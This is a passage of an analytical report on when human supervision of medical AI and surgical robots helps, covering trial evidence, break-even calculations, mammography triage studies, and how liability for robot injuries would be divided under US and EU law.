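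*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether supervision helps. It combines 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

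| Performance of people and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| People alone, where the people were better | +0.46 |

People did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. When one team ran the same experiment on several tasks, the AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If so, a hospital that shows its device outperforms its clinicians has some reason to doubt that they can supervise it.

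The average is a poor guide to any particular medical device because results varied greatly between experiments. The participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, and all the experiments appeared before July 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. That resembles a surgeon accepting or rejecting a suggested cutting line, but not a surgeon watching a device mill bone. Average performance would also barely reflect the benefit of a supervisor whose only useful act in a thousand cases was to prevent a death.

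Evidence from radiology also gives some support to the claim that supervision adds little. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their readings on average, because they gave it too little weight. The surgeons who accepted wrong overlays made the opposite mistake. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to clinicians.

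Other trials report that doctors and AI work well together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who first consulted an AI designed for collaboration scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study of knee injuries in which AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that doctors and AI together can outperform either alone.

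The figures from the diagnosis trial and the knee study compare doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't, so they show that AI helps doctors. To find out whether doctors help the AI, researchers have to compare doctors using AI with the AI alone. Doctors probably do help capsule software when patients have no lesions, since ProScan flagged most healthy patients in a bench test and doctors in the ARTIC trial rejected the false marks.

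### The supervisor's break-even point

Whether a supervisor helps depends on how often the machine errs, how well the supervisor tells right from wrong, and what each mistake costs. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's actions that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong actions the supervisor catches, and $H$ the harm avoided by each catch. Let $w$ be the share of correct actions the supervisor wrongly stops, and $h$ the harm each wrong stop causes. The supervisor does more good than harm if

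$$e \times c \times H > (1 - e) \times w \times h$$

The two sides are equal when

$$e = \frac{wh}{cH + wh}$$

In the gallbladder surgery experiment that STITCHES summarised, surgeons caught 39.4% of wrong suggestions and rejected 23.1% of correct ones.

| Harm of a wrong stop, compared with a missed error | The supervisor helps if the machine errs in more than |
|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 85% of actions |
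| Equal | 37% |
| One tenth | 5.5% |
| One hundredth | 0.6% |

If a wrong stop makes a bone mill wait for a minute while the surgeon rechecks its position, the harm could easily be a hundredth of the harm from a badly cut bone. Even this mediocre supervisor would then be worth having if the robot erred more than about once in 170 actions. But if a person could veto a defibrillator's shocks, a wrong veto might kill the patient, while a needless shock is painful but rarely fatal. A supervisor with the same rates would then do more harm than good unless the device was nearly always wrong.

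Reducing the harm done when a supervisor wrongly stops a robot strengthens the case for supervision as much as making those mistakes rarer. A manufacturer can therefore make supervisors more useful without further training by designing the robot to pause and resume safely.

The 39.4% and 23.1% can change as surgeons adapt to the machine. In the 1,000-suggestion example, surgeons who had adapted to a more reliable machine caught only 20% of errors but also rejected only 3% of correct suggestions. If a missed error and a wrong rejection do equal harm, those rates lower the break-even error rate from 37% to 13%. Supervision by these less watchful surgeons is easier to justify because wrong rejections have fallen by a much larger proportion than catches.

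The inequality also leaves out the supervisor's time. If a surgeon who watches a robot for an hour could have operated on someone else, the harm to that other patient should be added to the right-hand side.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Breast screening provides real data for this calculation. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to score 114,229 mammograms from one American centre and asked what would have happened if radiologists had not read those with the lowest scores. Radiologists had read them all, so the records show which cancers they caught and which patients they recalled unnecessarily for further tests.

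| AI clears scores up to | Share of mammograms cleared | Cancers among them | Cancers radiologists caught | Recalls without cancer | Recalls without cancer per cancer caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 593 | 297 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 2,444 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 5,803 | 41 |

At the highest threshold, ignoring the cost of their time, the radiologists did more good than harm if missing a cancer is more than 41 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would probably say it is, since a missed cancer can kill, while most unnecessary recalls lead to some anxious weeks and perhaps a biopsy. The case for dropping the radiologist is stronger at the lowest threshold, but the figure of 297 is based on just two cancers.

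The averages also obscure which exams benefit most from a radiologist. For mammograms that scored between 0.05 and 0.20, radiologists made only 30 unnecessary recalls per cancer caught. A hospital deciding whether to raise its threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 should use that figure rather than the average of 41, because its radiologists would stop reading those exams.

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that clearing 36% of mammograms would not increase the total number of missed cancers. This assumes that radiologists, with fewer mammograms to read, would find 30% of the cancers they currently miss in the remaining mammograms. The researchers chose the 30% figure for illustration and say the true rate is unknown.

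A Spanish trial tested a similar withdrawal on 31,301 women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two readings of each woman's mammogram. In the first, two radiologists read it without AI. In the second, software cleared low-risk mammograms with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women, and the trial could not show that this increase was within its acceptable margin.

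This trial is probably the best evidence for withdrawing human readers, but only from some mammograms. The AI method treated every low-risk mammogram as normal, so all the cancers it found were in mammograms that radiologists had read. The trial supports moving radiologists' attention to the cases that need it most, but doesn't show that software could manage those cases alone.

The larger MASAI trial in Sweden was more cautious. Its software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports 44% less reading for radiologists, 29% more cancers found, and fewer aggressive cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The results support dropping the second radiologist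 for most women, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

### What a clean record proves

A hospital can estimate a machine's failure rate only by using it many times, and a short run of successes reveals surprisingly little. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with SRT-H's eight successes, statisticians ask at what rate $p$ such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

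$$(1 - p)^8 = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

The robot could therefore fail in up to about 31% of procedures, using a one-sided 95% bound. For larger samples, this bound is close to three divided by the number of cases.

| Procedures without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Researchers need about 1,000 operations without a failure to show that a robot fails in fewer than 3 of every 1,000. If one operation fails, they need about 1,600 in total.

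Even a perfect record doesn't show how a surgical robot fails. One robot might stop and wait when it loses track of the anatomy, while another keeps cutting. Both could complete 1,000 operations without trouble, but the first would be much safer to leave unsupervised. To find out which kind it has, the manufacturer would have to provoke failures, for example by covering the camera or moving the tissue.

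The calculation is also valid only if the test cases resemble later patients. SRT-H's eight gallbladders were outside the body and didn't bleed, so even the 31% applies only to organs in that condition.

### When the software or the patients change

A clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026), a news release about a paper by surgeons and researchers at King's College London, points out that regulators authorise a device in the form its manufacturer submits, but robots that use AI can keep learning afterwards.

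After a small update, the robot's old record is still some evidence about the new version, but how much depends on what changed. If the manufacturer restarted the count with each version and released one every six months, the hospitals using the robot would need to perform about 170 operations a month between them to reach 1,000 clean cases, and they would get there just as the next version arrived.

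Capsule software is much easier to retest than a surgical robot's, because engineers can run a new version on stored videos with known lesions. They can't do the same with recordings of a robot operating, because the recorded tissue doesn't respond when the new version moves the robot differently. To retest the robot, they would need a realistic simulator, animal tissue or more patients.

Performance can also shift when the software stays the same. When Google's mammography software ran live at 12 British sites, without influencing patients' care, researchers found that the cases differed enough from earlier ones to require a new threshold.

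Many faults are discovered only after hospitals start using a device. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* cites research that linked 60 AI-assisted devices to 182 recalls, at least 43% of them within a year of FDA authorisation. Not every recall involves a danger to patients. But if this pattern holds for surgical robots, a hospital that removes supervisors in the first year would be removing them when it knows least about the machine.

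### Unusual anatomy and shared flaws

Khanna and colleagues argue that surgery is too unpredictable for a robot to manage without a surgeon. Anatomy varies, earlier operations leave scars, and even a routine procedure can turn up something that changes what the surgeon should do. They add that surgeons rely on knowledge they can't put into words, which AI may never be able to copy.

SRT-H learned its movements from recordings instead of written rules. Recordings can pass on a skill that people can't explain, which weakens the point about unspoken knowledge.

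The point about unusual anatomy is stronger. Suppose a robot always fails on an arrangement of ducts that occurs in one patient in 500. Its overall failure rate is only 0.2%, and it has about a 14% chance of going 1,000 operations without meeting such a patient. A hospital might accept that average, but a patient with the unusual ducts faces certain failure. If scans can identify these patients beforehand, the hospital could give them a surgeon and let the robot operate alone on the others. If scans can't, the hospital needs someone or something to recognise the problem during the operation.

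Software also makes the same mistake everywhere. A surgeon with a bad habit injures only their own patients, but a faulty update can reach every hospital in a day. Suppose 500 hospitals each do four robotic operations a day, and an update makes the robot injure the 2% of patients with a particular anatomy. That is 40 injuries a day, or 280 if nobody sees the pattern for a week.

Supervisors who catch 39.4% of these errors would prevent about 16 injuries on the first day. More importantly, about 16 surgeons would have seen the robot make the same mistake. If they reported it promptly to one place, the manufacturer could withdraw the update that evening. The break-even calculation leaves out this benefit to later patients, so it can understate a supervisor's usefulness. But the surgeons could also all miss the same error, particularly if the robot's display reassures them in the same way.

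Hospitals could get some of this protection without supervising every operation. If surgeons watched a random 5% of operations, they would see about two faulty ones a day and have about a 90% chance of catching at least one within three days. In that time the robot would injure nearly 120 patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the surgeons could do with the time saved.

### Patients who want a person

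Khanna and colleagues also report that patients are reluctant to trust AI with diagnosis, and suggest that they may feel the same about surgery. The study they cite is from 2021, so attitudes may have changed.

If patients want a surgeon present because they think it makes the operation safer, evidence about results could change their minds. But some may want a person who can notice that they are frightened, explain afterwards what happened, or answer for a mistake, and a low failure rate doesn't meet those needs.

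A supervisor who can't affect the operation doesn't satisfy a patient's wish for human oversight. A patient who agrees to robotic surgery because a surgeon will be watching has been misled if the surgeon couldn't stop the robot in time. Respecting that wish therefore means either providing a supervisor who can intervene or telling the patient that nobody will be able to. Hospitals could offer a choice, though patients who insist on a supervising surgeon might have to wait longer.

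### Patients who have no surgeon

The usual reply to these objections is that people working without a machine also fail, and that waiting for a person does harm. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists missed 82 of the 223 cancers in the mammograms that the AI would have cleared at the highest threshold. Someone who can't reach a surgeon isn't helped by the fact that a supervised robot would be safer than an unsupervised one.

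Suppose 1,500 patients a year in a region need an operation, and there are enough surgeons to supervise robots for 500 of them. The death rate is 0.5% for supervised operations, 1% for unsupervised ones, and 5% for patients who don't get the operation. If every operation must be supervised, about 53 patients die each year, including 50 who never got the operation. If the robots treat all 1,500 patients unsupervised, 15 die.

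These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the access argument differs from the argument for withdrawal. The access argument can succeed even if supervision halves the death rate, because the alternative to an unsupervised operation is no operation. It assumes that the shortage is of supervising surgeons, but many hospitals without a surgeon also lack an anaesthetist, trained nurses or reliable electricity, none of which a robot supplies. Khanna and colleagues add that greater autonomy would require more hardware and sensors, which would raise the price of robots that poorer countries already can't afford.

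A robot's failures would also be least understood and most dangerous in hospitals without surgeons. The King's College researchers warn that research and industry are concentrated in rich countries and that biased data could reinforce inequalities. A robot tested on patients in Boston or London might have to treat more advanced disease in a rural hospital elsewhere, and nobody there could finish the operation if the robot stopped halfway.

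Remote surgery could widen access while keeping a human in the loop. Jacobs notes that surgeons have already used remotely controlled robots to remove prostates from patients in other countries. This brings surgery to places without surgeons, but each operation still takes a surgeon's full attention, so it doesn't let surgeons do more operations. A remote surgeon who approved only the dangerous steps could supervise several robots, if those steps could wait until the surgeon was free.

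The access argument is easier to make for software that reads images, because a clinic can copy software cheaply and a wrong answer doesn't leave a patient in the middle of surgery. Radiologists in the Spanish trial did 63.6% less reading per woman. At that rate, the same radiologists could screen about 2.7 times as many women, though the extra recalls would take up some of the time saved. A clinic with no radiologist could use the software by itself, but the women it flagged would still need someone to do the biopsy and treat any cancer.

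## Who answers for harm under nominal supervision

A surgical robot will eventually injure a patient, whether or not a surgeon supervises it. If the robot was working alone, the patient's lawyer has to pursue the manufacturer or the hospital. If a surgeon was in the room supervising, the lawyer can also pursue the surgeon, whose job was to stop the robot, even if nobody could have stopped it in time.

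### A cut that nobody could stop

Suppose a robot is freeing a gallbladder while a surgeon watches the camera image with her finger on the stop button. The manufacturer's instructions tell her to supervise continuously and stop the robot if it goes wrong. The software misidentifies a structure, and the blade moves towards the main bile duct, 2 mm away, at 5 mm per second. It reaches the duct in 0.4 seconds. The surgeon reacts quickly and presses the button after one second, but the robot has already cut the duct.

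It is easy to confuse three questions about this injury: who caused it, who could have prevented it, and who is liable for it.

| | Part in causing the injury | Last real chance to prevent it | Possible legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Chose the robot for this patient and started it | Before pressing start | Malpractice |
| Manufacturer | Wrote the software and set the blade's speed | Before the sale or the latest update | Product liability or negligence |
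| Hospital | Bought the robot and assigned the surgeon to watch it | Before scheduling the operation | Negligence |

All three helped cause the injury, since the duct would be intact if any of them had acted differently. Once the blade turned, none of them could prevent it. The surgeon's duty to watch the robot began when she pressed start, but her last real chance to prevent this error had just passed.

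### Meaningful human control

One way to judge the surgeon is to ask whether she had *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe the principle as a demand that humans, not computers, remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so morally responsible for them. They also note that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what such control means.

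In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues applied the idea of meaningful human control to surgery. They cite a warning from the campaign group Article 36 that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control over a weapon. They use "meaningful" to exclude a surgeon who only rubber-stamps the robot's actions, without enough time or information to judge them.

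If a surgical robot corrects the surgeon's hand movements, the surgeon must be able to override the corrections. If it performs a task by itself, the surgeon must monitor it and be ready to step in promptly, which takes more vigilance in soft tissue than in bone. If it proposes a strategy, the surgeon must understand the reasons for it and have time to compare it with the alternatives.

The surgeon in the example had no meaningful control over the cut, because 0.4 seconds was too short for her to judge and act. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a surgeon might be responsible for harm a robot causes if she failed in her duties of control and carrying them out more carefully might have prevented it. The surgeon here followed the instructions, so on this view the blame should pass to someone else.

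Suppose she had been looking at the anaesthetist when the blade turned. She would have neglected her duty, but the robot would have cut the duct even if she had been watching, so she still wouldn't be responsible for this injury. But the hospital would have good reason to reprimand her, since the next error might be slow enough to stop.

This approach sensibly addresses the surgeon's watching, but it doesn't settle who should answer for harm in her place. It also doesn't rule out letting a robot act beyond human control. Ficuciello and colleagues consider letting one act without a surgeon's approval in some emergencies, such as severe bleeding from a burst aneurysm, where speed might save the patient. A later chapter, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini's *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (2024), again identifies a possible tension between keeping control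 and doing what is best for the patient. If a hospital gives up the surgeon's control of a step for the patient's benefit, it should also stop describing her as the safeguard for that step.

### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
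2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict or control.
3. Nobody can therefore fairly be held responsible for some of what it does.

The argument is weak if the robot follows fixed rules, because its engineers could have worked out what it would do. It is stronger if the robot learned from recordings, as the gallbladder robot SRT-H did. The engineers of such a robot may have had no way to foresee that the blade would turn at that moment in that patient.

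But they didn't need to foresee that particular turn. They could expect the robot to make some wrong movements, since SRT-H often had to correct itself, and they could also have timed surgeons and found that nobody can stop a blade in 0.4 seconds. Anyone who knew both facts and still relied on the surgeon as the safeguard took a foreseeable risk with patients and can fairly be blamed for it.

If the robot fails in a way that nobody had reason to consider, despite thorough testing and sensible safeguards, there may be no one to blame. The patient still needs the duct repaired, and a legal system can make someone pay for that without finding anyone at fault.

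### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

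In the example, the robot's log would show that the surgeon pressed stop 0.6 seconds after the blade reached the duct. An investigator could write that she "failed to intervene in time", which would be true but would leave out that nobody could have intervened in time.

Leivaditis and colleagues similarly warn against using surgeons as a "liability sink" for failures they cannot control. They cite a survey in which 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians held the clinician responsible for an error made with AI assistance. Only 32.9% of the public and 43.8% of physicians held the vendor responsible, and fewer still blamed the healthcare organisation. Respondents could evidently choose more than one party.

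These figures fit Elish's claim that blame falls on the nearest human, but they don't show that this happens regardless of how much control the human had, because a doctor who follows bad advice could usually have rejected it. A better test would describe the bile duct injury to two groups, tell one that the surgeon had 0.4 seconds to react and the other that she had ten seconds, and compare how much each group blamed her.

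Surgeons may also accept the blame too readily. Hashimoto and colleagues report that surgeons in interview studies generally see themselves as the "captain of the ship", with ultimate responsibility for the patient. That attitude is admirable in patient care but a poor guide to who could have prevented this cut.

### How American law would divide the loss

Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) say that formal legal precedent on surgical AI is scarce, so any account of how an American court would decide this case is partly a forecast. The patient could bring claims against the surgeon, the manufacturer and the hospital.

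To win a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the surgeon departed from the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty would have done in similar circumstances, and that this caused the harm. No competent surgeon could have stopped the blade, so a claim based on how she watched the robot should fail. The patient would do better to argue that she shouldn't have used this robot so close to the duct, or that she lacked the training to use it.

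American courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. Hashimoto and colleagues note that judges have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software because a doctor must verify critical information independently. A doctor can check a guideline before acting on it, but if a court applied the same reasoning to a blade that a device moves autonomously, the surgeon would have to verify each movement in less time than it takes to react.

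*Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* argues that using a robot doesn't automatically shift liability from the surgeon, but adds possible causes of harm that a court may have to consider.

The manufacturer could be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn. The patient could argue that a slower blade, or a pause for approval near the duct, would have prevented the injury. The instructions also told the surgeon to stop the robot but didn't warn her that she might be unable to. The manufacturer would probably reply that it sold the robot for use under supervision, and that supervising was the surgeon's job.

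The patient's chances of winning a lawsuit against a manufacturer also depend on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims about the safety of devices that have premarket approval, such as implanted defibrillators. That protection generally doesn't extend to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, including most surgical robots.

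The hospital could be negligent if it failed to vet the robot, install updates or monitor its performance. It might also have to pay for the manufacturer's mistakes, because supply contracts can contain *indemnity clauses*, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury values the injury at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the manufacturer, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the surgeon. If the hospital had agreed to cover the manufacturer's losses, it would pay $850,000 and the manufacturer nothing, although the manufacturer had the best chance of preventing the injury.

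### The European rules from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will make the rules on defective products more favourable to patients, but it covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, so patients injured by a robot that a hospital bought in 2024 will generally have to rely on it. A substantial software update after the start date may bring an older robot under the new rules.

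The new directive defines software as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a distant server. Its developer is liable for a defect without having been at fault. The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but courts will presume some of this in certain situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
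- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Under European Union rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In the recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, the EU states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and it treats a machine user's lack of concentration as foreseeable behaviour. If a robot is safe only when the surgeon never looks away, its manufacturer would therefore have trouble defending it by pointing to the instruction to watch.

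The directive also suits cases of nominal supervision because a manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the injury. The manufacturer of the defective robot would owe the patient full compensation even if the surgeon had been looking away, and no contract could limit that liability. The manufacturer could still try to recover some of the money from the surgeon or the hospital under national law, but the patient wouldn't have to wait for the outcome.

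According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This closes much of the financial side of the responsibility gap. But unless a member state has removed the defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. The defence covers a case close to Matthias's unpredictable machine. It would be weak for the bile duct injury, because surgeons' reaction times are easy to measure.

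Patients can also lose their claim because the product is old. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If a hospital used the same robot for twelve years without a substantial modification, patients injured in the last two years would have no claim under the directive.

The hardest case is a robot that injures fewer ducts than surgeons do but still injures some. A patient could argue that cutting the wrong duct is an obvious malfunction, and the manufacturer could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a robot that never errs. If the manufacturer won and the surgeon had done nothing wrong, the patient could receive no compensation.

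### Keeping a supervisor for someone to sue

Liability can give a manufacturer a reason to keep a supervisor who never prevents an injury. Suppose a robot injures one patient in 1,000 and each injury costs $500,000 in compensation, or $500 per operation on average. If the robot works alone, the manufacturer pays the full $500. If a surgeon must supervise and courts assign 60% of the loss to surgeons, the manufacturer pays $200 per operation.

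The manufacturer therefore saves $300 per operation by requiring "continuous supervision" in its instructions, while the hospital pays for the surgeon's time. The hospital may gain nothing, particularly if it also pays for the surgeon's insurance. These numbers are invented, but the incentive exists whenever a supervisor takes on a larger share of the blame than of the control. The European directive weakens the incentive because the manufacturer must compensate the patient in full and can at best recover part of the money afterwards.

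The best defense of holding a named person responsible is that it gives that person a reason to refuse a bad device. A surgeon who might be sued will want to know how fast the blade moves, how long it takes to stop, and how often the device has gone wrong. If the answers are poor, she can decline to use the device. If a robot has no supervisor, it might reach the patient without anyone at the bedside having asked these questions.

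This is a good argument for making surgeons answer for the decision to use a robot. It doesn't justify blaming them for failing to stop one that nobody could have stopped. It also works only if the manufacturer provides the figures and the hospital lets surgeons refuse without penalty. Even then, a surgeon may not feel safe refusing. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public suggesting that clinicians who reject an AI's advice to depart from standard care are no safer from blame if the patient does badly.

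A hospital could get much the same benefit by naming the person who approves the purchase. That person has weeks to study the robot and can demand that the manufacturer slow the blade down. But they won't be there to notice that a particular patient's anatomy makes the robot unsuitable, so a surgeon would still have to decide in each case whether to use it.

### A manufacturer that accepts liability

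A manufacturer can also accept liability openly. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, checks retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images, so a clinic without an eye specialist can use it. Its manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has said it takes responsibility for the system's diagnostic performance when clinics use it as the label directs.

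Holding the manufacturer liable gives it a direct financial reason to reduce errors. It also spares a family doctor from answering for a diagnosis they aren't trained to check. In the robot example, full liability would cost the manufacturer $500 per operation, which it could include in the price. If slowing the blade halved the injuries, the manufacturer would save $250 per operation.

A manufacturer can accept liability for an eye test much more easily than for an operation. LumineticsCore looks for one disease and gives a limited set of results, which specialists can later check against the same photographs. In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon chooses the patient and may prepare the tissue before the robot starts. If the robot then cuts the wrong duct, the manufacturer could blame the surgeon's preparation.

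A manufacturer could still accept liability for a defined part of the operation, such as everything between the surgeon pressing start and the robot's next pause. The video and the robot's log would show what the surgeon and the robot had each done. But patients and hospitals should check the conditions. If the manufacturer accepts liability only for use "as labelled" and the label requires continuous supervision, the manufacturer could refuse to pay whenever the surgeon had looked away, even if watching would not have prevented the harm.

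### What patients want to know

Patients expect a surgeon to be present. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee within about three years. Twenty-three had had robot-assisted surgery, and another eight didn't know whether they had. The sample is small and comes from one hospital, and fewer than one in ten of the patients contacted took part, so the study's percentages are only a rough guide to what other patients think.

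Of the study's participants, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot. The proportion fell to 43% (46% in the study's abstract) if the robot controlled the instruments, and to 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present. One woman feared a glitch that might make it "too late for the surgeon to correct", as happens in the bile duct example.

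Wu and colleagues don't report whom the patients would hold responsible for an injury. The survey cited by Leivaditis and colleagues suggests that many would blame the clinician, but its respondents were members of the general public, and the questions were about AI-assisted errors, not robots. *Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age* notes that some patients seem to see the robot as partly acting for itself, though the evidence is limited. Such patients might blame the surgeon less, or blame her for letting the robot act.

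The interviews are more informative about disclosure. Patients chose what they would need to know from a list of 18 topics, which included these:

| Topic | Patients who would need to know |
|---|---|
| How the surgeon will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The surgical team's experience with robots | 86% |
| How much autonomy the robot will have | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a robot failure | 74% |
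| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
| Payments between the surgeon or hospital and the manufacturer | 22% |

Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain to patients how the surgeon and the AI will divide the work and what safeguards exist, such as the surgeon's power to override the AI. Ficuciello and colleagues also think information about this power may be crucial to a patient's decision. They suggest bringing in an engineer if the surgeon can't answer the patient's questions about the robot.

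In the bile duct example, the surgeon should tell the patient that near the duct the robot may move faster than she can react, and that if it cuts the duct, she will have to repair the damage. She should also say how often that has happened and offer an operation without the robot if one is available.

This disclosure can weaken the patient's legal position. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that the surgeon isn't automatically liable when a properly explained and unavoidable risk causes harm. A manufacturer might therefore welcome a consent form that lists a dangerous blade speed as a known risk. But the patient's signature shouldn't excuse the design, because the manufacturer chose the speed and could have lowered it.
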